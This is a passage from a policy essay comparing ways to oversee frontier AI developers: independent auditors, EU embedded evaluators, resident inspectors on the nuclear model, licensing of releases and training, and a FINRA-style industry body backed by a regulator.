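Like internal auditors, the auditors in Illinois will have no agreed standard for what makes a laboratory safe. An outside auditor can at least confirm that a company ran the tests it said it ran. Whether the auditor will report bad news depends on who hires it. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required the board's audit committee, rather than the executives, to hire a listed company's auditor, and created a body to inspect the auditors. An AI audit law could copy both measures.

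The European Commission is considering "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Its AI Office invited experts to a workshop on the idea in a *Call for participants* published in November 2026. OpenAI's new pilot with four outside organisations is similar, but OpenAI set it up itself. The AI Office asks who should grade the evaluators, what they may publish, when a company may black out part of a report, and whether the report should state if the missing parts affect its conclusions. Without a rule requiring that statement, a company could remove the most worrying evidence and readers would not know how much it mattered.

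Nuclear regulation is a tougher model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They work for the government, so the plant cannot dismiss them. An inspector at OpenAI in June 2026 might have seen the suspicious activity that staff linked to a test and decided not to stop, or might have missed it, as several OpenAI teams did. But the inspector would have had a duty to ask questions and no stake in the launch.

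People who work inside a company for years may start to see things its way. Nuclear inspectors normally have to move to another plant after seven years for this reason, and the AI Office suggests rotation and cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators. Leaving the checking to the company's own employees is even riskier. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In AI, the best evaluators can also earn far more at the companies they evaluate, and a job offer may influence someone who would never take a bribe.

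Embedded evaluators also partly answer the complaint that governments know too little. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman wrote in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that AI's complexity and speed would make it almost impossible for governments to make relevant rules at a reasonable pace. Fried and Reiter likewise accept that the government has limited ability to regulate AI. A regulator that can send qualified outsiders into a laboratory does not have to write a new rule for each new model. The European Commission also has a panel of independent scientists, which held its first meeting in person in November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Governments have more expertise than they did in 2023, though the companies' knowledge has grown at least as fast.

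### Licensing before release

Under a licensing system, a developer would have to convince an agency that a model was safe enough before releasing it, as a drug company must before selling a new medicine. SB 53, by contrast, lets a company release a model unless its own framework forbids it. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. With licensing, the decision to release would no longer depend on whether directors heard about the danger or dared to act.

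Sam Altman recommended licensing to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Critics of his first position had suspected that he wanted licences to keep out smaller competitors, a common way for industries to benefit from their own regulation. Limiting licences to the most capable models would reduce that danger, since few small companies can afford to train one.

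A stronger objection is that licensing would delay releases. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review an ordinary new drug within about ten months of accepting the application, and an AI company may release several models in that time. An agency could move faster if its inspectors were already inside the company and knew the model before the application arrived. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* raises the further problem that free Chinese models are catching up. If American models waited for months while similar Chinese ones were free to download, the delay would do the companies a lot of harm and give the public little protection. Licensing would therefore work best, and matter most, for a model well ahead of anything available elsewhere.

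A licence for releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and neither would the safety committee's power to halt a release. To cover that risk, a government would also have to license the training and testing of the largest models. This is more intrusive but perhaps easier to enforce. Just Security calls computing power the most promising target for regulation, because advanced AI depends on huge numbers of specialised chips from a handful of companies. A laboratory would also struggle to move or hide a data centre, although it can move its headquarters quickly.

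Any agency that can refuse a licence can also use the threat of refusal for other purposes. Given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, officials might plausibly hint that a company would get its licence sooner if it dropped its limits on military use. But the administration already held back models in June 2026 without a licensing law, and a good statute with limits like those on Belgium's golden shares might make misuse harder than it is now.

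Some companies have accepted a much milder version. By May 2026, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and xAI had agreed to give US officials early access to new models for national security testing, according to Olson (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*. Early access lets officials warn a company about a danger, but the arrangement is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the warnings can withdraw.

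### An industry body with a regulator behind it

Companies could also police one another, with the government supervising. American stockbrokers who deal with the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the rules and hears appeals. An AI version could pay salaries closer to the industry's and update its technical standards faster than a legislature could.

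The nuclear industry provides the most relevant example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams of experienced operators inspect and grade each plant. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect, before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, the institute wrote a scathing letter to the owner's directors, and the company's chairman and president soon left. The inspectors gave the board an account independent of the plant's managers, but the board acted on it only after the government's shutdown had cut off the plant's revenue.

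AI developers would find this harder to copy. Utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they lost little by helping each other, and each stood to suffer if another's plant had an accident. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff. An agreement among them to delay a dangerous model could also break antitrust law unless the government authorised it. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, shares safety research but cannot punish its members.

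Insurance gives the nuclear institute some of its influence, because plants with good grades pay lower premiums. That may not work for the worst AI risks. As the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs point out, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. An AI industry body would therefore depend even more than the nuclear one on a government able and willing to shut a member down.
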